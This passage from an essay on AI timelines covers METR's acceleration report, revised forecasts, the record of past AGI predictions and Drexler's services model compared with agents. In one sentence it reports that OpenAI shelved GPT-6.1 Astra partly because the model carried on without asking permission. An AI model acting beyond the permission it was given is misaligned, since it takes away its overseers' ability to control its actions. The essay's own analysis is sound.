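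Their argument starts from METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. They infer that AI has sped progress up to 1.7 times its earlier rate, which is close to 1 plus 80% of a 0.9 rise. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when an SAR would arrive.

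| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' "research taste", their skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
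| Keep only the runs of their model that show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, so their forecast dates could be too late. The last method includes it, but gives a later date when limited to runs that also have a speed-up of only 1.2 in May.

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's own staff report. Keeping only the runs that match METR's figure also assumes that figure is correct. Suppose a forecaster believed the August model, which put the chance of a speed-up this large at 4%. She thinks METR would report one 90% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After the report, she should put the chance that it is real at 27% (0.036 / (0.036 + 0.096)). Lifland and colleagues concluded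 instead that their model had been wrong. They may well be right, but they could not say with confidence where the error was.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, shortened his forecast too. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence, by which he means AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. His reasons include METR's report and AI's results in mathematics and computer science. In a lecture covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that October's advances in mathematics had surpassed those of the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same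 way. He accepts that machine learning is messier and more limited by compute. But companies are investing far more in automating it, and Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing what follows if a trend simply continues and gave no probability that it will, though some readers took her to be claiming more.

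Dwarkesh Patel had been one of the better-known doubters of short timelines, mainly because models lack continual learning. Patel (2025) offered an even bet that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) pointed out that companies were paying to train specific skills, such as using Excel, into their models in advance. A system that learned like a person would pick up these skills at work, so the spending suggested that such a system was not close. By November 2026, Patel had joined those moving towards shorter timelines, according to Zvi.

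Some researchers had changed their minds before METR reported. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimated that models' time horizons on easily checked software tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected them to be four times as long. In September, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concluded that full automation of AI research within a few years "should be taken seriously", but noted that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could finish in hours or days.

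### Who remains unconvinced

Zvi agrees with the direction of these revisions but not their full size. He puts the probability of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people who changed their forecasts because of METR should have done so months earlier, since the companies had already been describing similar progress.

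Other critics do not accept that faster research would lead to an intelligence explosion. According to Mother Jones, one told readers that METR's report "is missing too much" because of Anthropic's redactions. OpenAI's report of a smaller speed-up strengthened the critics' case. They also argue that recent gains depended on huge increases in spending that may not continue, and that AI's effects are harder to see in the economy than on tests. On this view, AI could still surpass people in many fields and transform society, but it would take longer.

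Gary Marcus dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction when it came out, and Andrej Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Neither statement was a response to the November evidence. The large surveys weren't either. Their respondents had not seen the report, so their answers don't show that it failed to change their minds.

In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, *AI 2027* co-author Scott Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He thought automated research could bring the date forward, while problems with memory or a shortage of compute around 2028 could push it back. He also thought AI might be able to do these jobs ten years or more before it actually does even half of them.

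### The forecasts side by side

| Who and when | Milestone | Condition | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2016 | HLMI | Science continues undisrupted | 50% by 2061 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, 2022 | HLMI | Same | 50% by 2059 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | HLMI | Same | 50% by 2047 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | All occupations automatable | Same | 50% by 2116 | *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* |
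| AI researchers, December 2024 | HLMI | Same | 50% by 2042 | Portfolio |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | All occupations automatable | Same | 50% by 2098 | Portfolio |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical jobs | Panel agrees it exists before 2100 (80% likely) | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | Same | Median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
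| Metaculus, July 2026 | "General AI system", with a robotics test | None | Median October 2032 | Metaculus question list |
| 103 researchers, October 2026 | AGI at the level of a well-trained person | None | 47% already or within two years | Playtech |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | None | 50% by 2034 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Altman, January 2025 | AGI | None | "Probably" by January 2029 | Bloomberg interview |
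| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | None | Possibly in one to two years | His essay |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | None | 50% by 2030 | Davos panel |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | Same | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
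| Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence | No slowdown | About 1 in 3 within a year | Zvi |

### What they still disagree about

Different definitions explain little of the gap between the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts and the AI Futures Project. Both milestones leave out physical work, and TED-AI is harder, because it requires beating the top experts instead of the 90th percentile. Someone who gives TED-AI a 35% chance before 2028 should give the institute's AGI about the same chance, allowing for possible delays over its price, release and the panel's agreement. The institute's median expert implied a chance of only about 20% by 2039.

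The forecasts' different conditions also don't fully explain the gap. The experts had to allow for a pause or a war, while the AI Futures Project excluded a deliberate slowdown. If the experts had assumed a 50% chance of a slowdown that would rule out AGI before 2039, removing that possibility would raise their 20% to 40%. That is about the same as the project's lower figure, but for a date 11 years later. METR's report can't fully explain the gap either, because in August Kokotajlo already expected an SAR before 2029.

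HLMI is even harder to achieve, because "every task" includes physical ones, yet the 2024 researchers expected it eight years earlier than the institute's experts expected AGI. This gap seems to depend more on who was asked and how the questions were worded than on the milestones.

The main remaining disagreement is about how much AI progress will speed up further AI research. Two forecasters could agree about every benchmark and still disagree widely on timing because of it. Suppose both think an SAR in 2027 is 80% likely if this feedback is strong and 10% likely if it is weak. If one gives strong feedback a 50% chance and the other gives it a 10% chance, their overall forecasts will be 45% and 17%.

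Experts also disagree about how far skill at work that is easy to check carries over to other work. Someone can expect an SAR in 2027 but TED-AI only years later, because much other white-collar work is harder to check. The AI Futures Project expects the gap to be short because SARs would work on closing it.

The difference is clearer in near-term predictions than in distant ones. The institute's median expert gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. METR had just measured a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If that doubled every four months, it would reach eight hours in less than six months.

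### Selection, incentives and shared information

Every group of forecasters is selected in some way. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey and received 2,052 replies, about 10%. In the 2023 survey, Korzekwa and colleagues found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether people with unusual views were more likely to reply. Frontier companies also publish less than they used to, so the survey probably under-represents the people who see the newest models. Superforecasters have good records, but mostly on questions that resolved within a year or two. Metaculus relies on volunteers. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found an AI company or join a group that forecasts AI takeover, and journalists looking for a dissenting view call the best-known dissenters.

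The heads of AI laboratories have the clearest commercial motive to predict that AGI is near, because that belief helps them raise money and recruit. Safety organisations also attract donors when danger seems close. Researchers working on alternatives to language models gain if those models stall. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting language models. Some forecasters argue against their apparent interests. Christiano, for example, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but wants development to slow down. These motives are a reason to examine the arguments more carefully, but they cannot show which forecast is wrong.

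The people who revised their forecasts in November also share information. Christiano and Cotra are married, and METR, where Cotra works, wrote the report that Christiano and the AI Futures Project both cite. Christiano then explained his views on Patel's podcast. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) recalls the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner saying that "long timelines aren't what they used to be" at The Curve, a conference of a few hundred people in Berkeley. When several people shorten their timelines after reading the same report, their revisions are much closer to one piece of new evidence than to several. Metaculus users can see the site's combined forecast, and academics learn from the same papers and conferences, so their answers are not independent either. AI Impacts' respondents probably influence one another least, but most of them know little about unreleased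 models.

Finally, a forecast can be out of date by the time it is read. AI Impacts published its latest answers 21 months after collecting them, and they predate nearly all of the growth in reasoning models and coding agents. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel four months before GPT-6 Astra, and even the Cybernews poll came before METR's report. Altman's remark about the presidential term is almost two years old. The AI Futures Project has the most recent forecast, but it finished the work within five days of METR's report and warned that the modelling might contain errors because it had worked so quickly.

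## How accurate have earlier forecasts been?

In the 1950s and 1960s, leading AI researchers wrongly predicted human-level machines within a few decades. In the 2020s, most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores. Forecasts about jobs, cars and hospitals have often been too optimistic, even when the technology improved as fast as predicted.

### The early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In a 1965 book on automation, Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation.

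In 1970 Life magazine printed an article by Brad Darrach that quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. This is the most extreme prediction from that period, but its attribution is the least certain, because Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him. The 1965 and 1967 predictions are better evidence, because Simon and Minsky published them in their own books.

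Funders lost patience well before the forecast dates. In 1966 a US government committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and American agencies cut their support. In Britain, a critical 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill led to similar cuts. Funding fell again in the late 1980s, when companies lost interest in programs that applied rules collected from specialists. Researchers call these periods of reduced funding "AI winters".

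### Is AGI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, AGI is always about 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, using a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They reported that 21 of 62 experts (34%) and 13 of 33 non-experts (39%) had predicted it would arrive in 16 to 25 years. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting AGI.

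That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Several people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Darrach, the journalist, counted as an expert, while Marcus Hutter, who formulated the theoretical agent AIXI, did not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field.

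| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect human-level AI in 10 to 25 years, perhaps because people who expect it soon are more likely to work on it.

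Roughly two thirds of the predictions fell outside the range in both versions of the analysis, so the joke describes at most about a third of them. The database also over-represents people who volunteer a date. When a source reported many experts' opinions, Armstrong entered only the median, so a whole survey counted as much as one person's prediction. Most computer scientists in Donald Michie's survey from the early 1970s did not expect human-level AI within 40 years, so Simon and Minsky, though prominent, may not have been typical.

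The study also offers an explanation, independent of the spreadsheet, for why such forecasts tend to be poor. People become good at predicting things when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. AGI forecasters have no past cases to learn from, and most must wait decades to find out whether they were right. Armstrong and Sotala add that progress is easier to predict when it needs only money and hard work than when it needs a new idea. Their example of the latter was the Riemann hypothesis, which they thought was probably not close to a solution and which remained unsolved for another 14 years.

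### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts of test scores can be checked within a year or two, so much more is known about how accurate they have been. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares 18 months of progress with his own forecasts and those of others, including the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which he joined in August 2025.

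| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
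| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most of the panel's, so the typical panelist was further off. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. The Forecasting Research Institute had seen a similar pattern in a 2022 tournament. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses 38 resolved questions from that tournament and finds that participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on three tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading.

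The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI progress is too strong for 2025, though it fits 2026 better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median respondent to one survey expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, at 88% compared with the best model's 81%.

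Todd attributes part of his error to how he extended the curves. Test scores usually follow an S-curve, in which the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), grow by a constant factor over each equal period. Suppose a model scores 2% and the odds double every four months. The score rises to 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40% and 57% over the next two years. A forecaster who saw only the first rise and added two points every four months would predict 14% after two years instead of 57%.

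The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. The results of autumn 2026 came about 28 years earlier than that forecast, though official recognition may take a few more years. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

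### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, is unusually easy to grade because it includes numbers and dates. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think AGI will probably come after 2029.

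In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own scenario by comparing how long each development took with how long the scenario had predicted. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took six months instead of two, a third of the predicted pace. Overall, the project put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Coding was behind, with the best model scoring 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 against a predicted 85%.

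One grade depended on which version of the forecast the project used. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 0.66 times the pace of the project's published curve, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the project's model that matched the scenario.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped some older predictions, so the rise does not reflect faster progress alone. They called the scenario's account of early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate, but considered its account of mid-2026 a miss. China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and American companies had not reached the level of security the scenario described.

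AI's contribution to the speed of research received a much lower grade than most items in August, partly because the project had lowered its estimate of that contribution for early 2025. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was also surprised, having expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Such a large change in the grade within three months reflects both how fast the acceleration was and how poorly anyone could measure it.

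Naam judges the scenario far less favourably. He calculates that it overestimated the length of real research tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. Both verdicts could be right, because the project graded time horizons on METR's tidy tasks, while Naam used tasks from inside OpenAI and Google.

Kokotajlo also wrote a blog post in 2021 describing how AI might develop up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right, though American limits on chip exports to China and an AI that beat people at the game Diplomacy both came sooner than he expected. Scott Alexander wrote that assessment and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so it isn't independent.

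### Company leaders and sceptics

Predictions from company leaders and sceptics can be graded the same way, by checking whether the stated event happened by the stated date. Jessica Taylor does this every year, including in *2025 in AI predictions*. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does the same for 12 well-known claims. Five had been settled by August, and only one of them had come true. In the table, "open" means the date has not passed.

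| Prediction | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Dario Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger |
| Gary Marcus: no system solves more than four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher: models work alone for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | Roughly correct at 50% success on METR's tasks, missed at 80% |
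| Gary Marcus: household robots are "all demo and very little product" | End of 2026 | Open |
| Anthropic: AI matches Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Early 2027 | Open |

Some forecasts missed their dates narrowly. Observer (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's own figure for May was a little over 80%. Even if the higher figure is right, Amodei's claim came true four months late and at one company. Todd suggests reading "in six months" in leaders' forecasts as "in six to 18 months". Musk's prediction would still have been wrong with this correction, and nobody has tested it on predictions about AGI.

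Marcus did well, but a prediction that AI will fail a set of hard tasks within months is easier to get right than a prediction that it will succeed. He did worse on mathematics. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in that field in July 2025, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Other sceptics have made forecasts too distant for anyone alive today to check. LessWrong's page on AGI scepticism quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as doubting that AI would match people "in the next couple of centuries". A comparison that leaves out such statements, and counts only the dramatic near-term claims of optimists, is biased in favour of sceptics.

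Open predictions from both camps can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* gave Anthropic's forecast about a 6% chance of coming true. On the other side, *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by the end of that year. That prediction looks doubtful if METR is right about Anthropic, but people could disagree about what counts as "meaningfully".

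A simple verdict of right or wrong also hides how wrong a forecast was. Taylor marks as false a 2024 post in which Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that a particular line of OpenAI models would solve a Millennium problem during 2025. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution nine months after that deadline. A common alternative, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

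B = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. McLau scores 0.36 for his failed prediction. Todd's 7% forecast scores 0.86 if the 2026 results stand, although his caution looked more sensible at the time.

### Cars, hospitals and jobs

In 2019 Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, but expansion to other cities took years. Robotaxis still need people for some small tasks. Observer reports that Waymo pays delivery drivers to close doors that passengers leave open.

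Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years. Hospitals still employ and train them. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Radiologists also advise other doctors and perform procedures, so hospitals would still have needed them even if he had been right about images.

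An analysis for Open Philanthropy found a similar contrast in a Metaculus tournament with prize money. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, scientific publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Nobody else had thoroughly checked the results.

Recent forecasts of AI use don't all fit that pattern, since AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI's help both exceeded expectations. AI's effects on total employment and output have been small so far, as most forecasters, including Todd, expected. Observer argues that *AI 2027* placed economic disruption too late because entry-level workers were already losing out. It cites unemployment of 5.7% among recent US graduates at the end of 2025, compared with 4.4% overall. That gap is consistent with the argument, but it does not show how much AI contributed.

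### Does a good record on benchmarks support a date for AGI?

Suppose two forecasters both predicted that AI would score 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. One thinks mathematical skill will carry over to work that is hard to check and expects AGI in 2028, while the other thinks it won't and expects AGI in 2050. The score was equally likely on both views, so it gives no reason to prefer either date. It does count against late dates that assumed AI would stall in mathematics.

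A run of accurate forecasts is also weaker evidence of skill if they all depend on the same judgement. Reasoning models raised scores in mathematics, programming and science at about the same time, so someone who correctly expected these models to keep improving would have forecast well in all three subjects.

The underestimates of the past two years are still a reason to raise near-term forecasts of test scores, particularly those from superforecasters. They are a much weaker reason to predict an earlier date for AGI, which also depends on lasting memory, judgement and reliability over long projects.

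### Do sixty years of premature claims count against AGI?

People have predicted AGI since the 1950s and have always been wrong. Sceptics can point to this record, but it is consistent with AGI arriving in either 2030 or 2090, because in both cases every prediction of an earlier date will have failed.

Even someone who ignored all other evidence could not conclude that AGI is very far off. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of a first success after repeated failures. After n failed attempts, the chance of at least one success in the next m is

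P = m / (n + m + 1)

If each of the 70 years since the field's founding conference in 1956 counts as one failed attempt, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But research effort has grown enormously, so years may be the wrong unit. If the next ten years bring as much effort as the previous 70, those ten years count as 70 attempts and the chance rises to about 50%. We cannot tell from the historical record which unit is right.

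The old failures do discredit arguments that extrapolate from a few intellectual tasks to all human work. Simon had seen programs prove theorems and solve puzzles, and he assumed that the rest of human work would follow within 20 years. Anyone who now extrapolates from proofs and code to all white-collar work is making a similar assumption and needs evidence for it. Results on whole jobs provide some evidence, and they are more relevant than another perfect score in mathematics. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, the best agent's success rate on freelance projects rose from 2.5% to 16%.

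## Could systems short of AGI deliver the same benefits?

People hope that AI will cure diseases, speed up science and make goods and services cheaper. AI can contribute to all of these without matching people across most cognitive tasks. How much it can contribute depends on whether a collection of narrower systems can do the same work as AGI, and on whether a lack of intelligence is what limits these benefits.

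### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described how AI could do everything a general agent could do without any single system being such an agent. He called this "comprehensive AI services". Each service does a limited job, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, and stops when it has finished. Some services develop new ones by working out what a user wants, suggesting designs, building and testing a system, and improving it when users report problems.

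Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space and the services as tiles that cover parts of it. A request that falls on a tile goes to that service. A request that falls in a gap goes to a development service, which builds a new tile, so the first request of a new kind is slow and expensive and later ones are cheap. Software could match requests to services by describing both as lists of numbers, called vectors, and measuring how closely they point in the same direction:

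cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

Here q describes the request and k describes a service. In an invented example with two-number vectors, the first number is how much vision a task needs and the second is how much language. A request at (3, 1) scores 0.997 with an image-labelling service at (4, 1) but only 0.32 with a translation service at (0, 5), so it goes to the image-labelling service. Real systems use far longer vectors. Drexler notes that the online retailer Alibaba was already matching billions of products to customers this way.

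Taken together, Drexler's services would not fall short of AGI. He writes that "comprehensive" in "Comprehensive AI Services" effectively means the same as "general" in AGI. He considers it unnecessary to pack all the abilities into one agent that pursues broad goals and redesigns itself. Since a complete set of services would meet several common definitions of AGI, the harder question is whether an incomplete set, with people filling the gaps, could deliver the same benefits.

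### How services might develop a drug

Drexler uses biomedical research as an example because it already consists of many different jobs. The table applies his idea to a single drug.

| Step | What services could do | What still needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a target | Search papers and genetic data for proteins linked to the disease | Whether the protein causes the disease or only accompanies it |
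| Design a molecule | Predict the protein's shape and propose molecules that bind to it | How to trade off strength, side effects and ease of manufacture |
| Test it in the laboratory and in animals | Plan experiments, control robots and analyse results | Whether a bad result counts against the molecule or the target |
| Run clinical trials | Find eligible patients and monitor safety data | How much risk to accept and when to stop |
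| Seek approval | Draft the application and check the data | Whether the benefits justify the risks |

The hardest judgements involve more than one step. Suppose the drug damages the liver in animal tests. The design service would propose a different molecule, but if the liver needs the target protein, any molecule that blocks the protein will do the same damage. Someone has to connect the test result with the original choice of target. Drexler would give this work to a coordinating service under human supervision. He counts human oversight of funding, treatment and experiments on living subjects as part of the task, because law and ethics require it.

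A single general agent might not be much faster than a set of narrower AI services. Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, with three for research, one for decisions and six for trials and approval. Services that did the research ten times as fast would cut the total to 7.3 years. An AGI that also made the decisions ten times as fast would cut it to 6.4. Neither would shorten the time patients must take the drug before doctors can tell whether it works.

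In drug development, better judgement could matter more than speed. About 90% of drugs that enter clinical trials fail. A system that picked targets well enough to raise the success rate from 10% to 20% would double the number of new drugs from the same number of trials. The argument for AGI in medicine therefore depends mainly on whether it would make better choices than scientists with good specialised tools.

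### Would agents replace tools anyway?

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, while an agent would also drive the route.

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, gives two reasons why agents would outcompete tool AIs. First, people slow a system down. If human checks take up half the time needed for each financial trade, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the speed. Second, people may stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where each player uses a chess program, human players at first improved on the programs' choices, but by about 2007 the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games.

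The other reason is that agents can think better, because they choose which data to collect and how much computation to spend on it. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a bug. An agent that picks each test after seeing the last result can start in the middle, halve the range every time, and find the faulty version in ten tests. A system that has to list all its tests in advance needs about a thousand.

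Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as capable as tools. An agent can always choose not to act, and then it is a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved partly because it carried on without asking permission, had not learned this reliably.

By 2026 developers had built much of what Gwern predicted. Leading models search the web, write and run programs, and adjust how long they reason, often without a person approving each step. But much of their ability still comes from pretraining, during which a model takes no actions.

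Drexler's account also fits today's systems in several ways. He counted agents among the services. He expected developers to keep a system's development separate from its use, and most products still have fixed weights between releases. He cited a translation model that sent each piece of text to a few of its thousands of small "expert" networks, and many large language models now use a similar design.

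Drexler was less accurate about how broad a single model could be. In 2019 he found it hard to imagine what it could mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. One language model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions, and developers adapt it to new jobs instead of building a new system each time. As an invented example, suppose a service costs $10 million to build from scratch, or $100,000 to adapt from a general model that cost $1 billion. The general model becomes cheaper after about 101 services. Drexler also expected broad, highly capable services to come before equally capable general agents. But companies released general agents while many jobs, including most complete freelance projects, still had no dependable AI service.

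The two still disagree about important decisions. Drexler accepts that speed favours AI in trading and combat but sees little pressure for people to give up control of strategy. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also offer people excellent options. OpenAI's "automated research intern" works roughly like this, since people still set the research priorities. But choosing helps only while people can tell which option is best, and the chess players eventually could not.

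### Two specialised systems that worked

AlphaFold, from DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Finding the shape in the laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes the second version. This version first looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch when the protein folds. One part of the network uses such clues to estimate how the amino acids are arranged relative to one another, and another part places them in three dimensions. AlphaFold then refines the result by feeding it back in several times.

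DeepMind trained AlphaFold on about 170,000 known protein structures. In a 2020 contest on proteins whose shapes had not yet been published, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold also estimates the reliability of each part of a prediction, which helps scientists decide what to check. However, it covers one part of the drug table and cannot predict whether blocking a protein will help patients.

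DeepMind's GraphCast has had similar success in weather forecasting. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam et al., 2023) describes how it uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then uses its own predictions as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. GraphCast learned from 39 years of weather records. Because errors could build up over the steps, DeepMind also trained it to predict several steps in a row.

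Lam and colleagues found that the AI model GraphCast was more accurate than the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast needed less than a minute on one specialised chip, while the physics-based forecast took about an hour on a supercomputer. In 2025 the European centre began running its own AI model alongside the physics-based one. These AI models still depend on earlier work, because they learned from records that a physical model had helped to reconstruct, and they usually rely on conventional methods to estimate the current weather.

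### Where general models overtook specialised ones

| Test | Specialised system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | Med-PaLM 2: 86.5% | GPT-4: 90.2% |
| 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics | o1-ioi: 213 points | o3: 396 points |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 in 2024: 28 of 42 points | Gemini Deep Think in 2025: 35 of 42 points |

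The medical comparison comes from a 2023 study in which Nori and colleagues at Microsoft changed only how they prompted GPT-4, for example by having it reason through each question several times and combining the answers. Google had trained Med-PaLM 2 for medicine. In programming, OpenAI gave o1-ioi extra training and a hand-written strategy for the contest, including ways to group and select candidate programs. The later o3 did better without that strategy and with the same number of submissions. In mathematics, experts had to translate the 2024 problems into Lean for AlphaProof, whereas Deep Think was given its problems in ordinary language.

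None of these comparisons isolates the effect of specialising. The general systems had different or newer underlying models, and the two mathematics contests had different problems. A medical version of GPT-4 might have beaten plain GPT-4. But the results show how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead. A company that spends a year tuning a model for one profession may find the next general model does the job better.

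Specialised programs can also do things that general models do poorly. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor observe that language models are mediocre at chess at best. But an agent with internet access can download a chess engine and play far better than any person. Using a specialised program this way is close to what Drexler had in mind, except that a general model does the coordinating.

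### When specialisation wins

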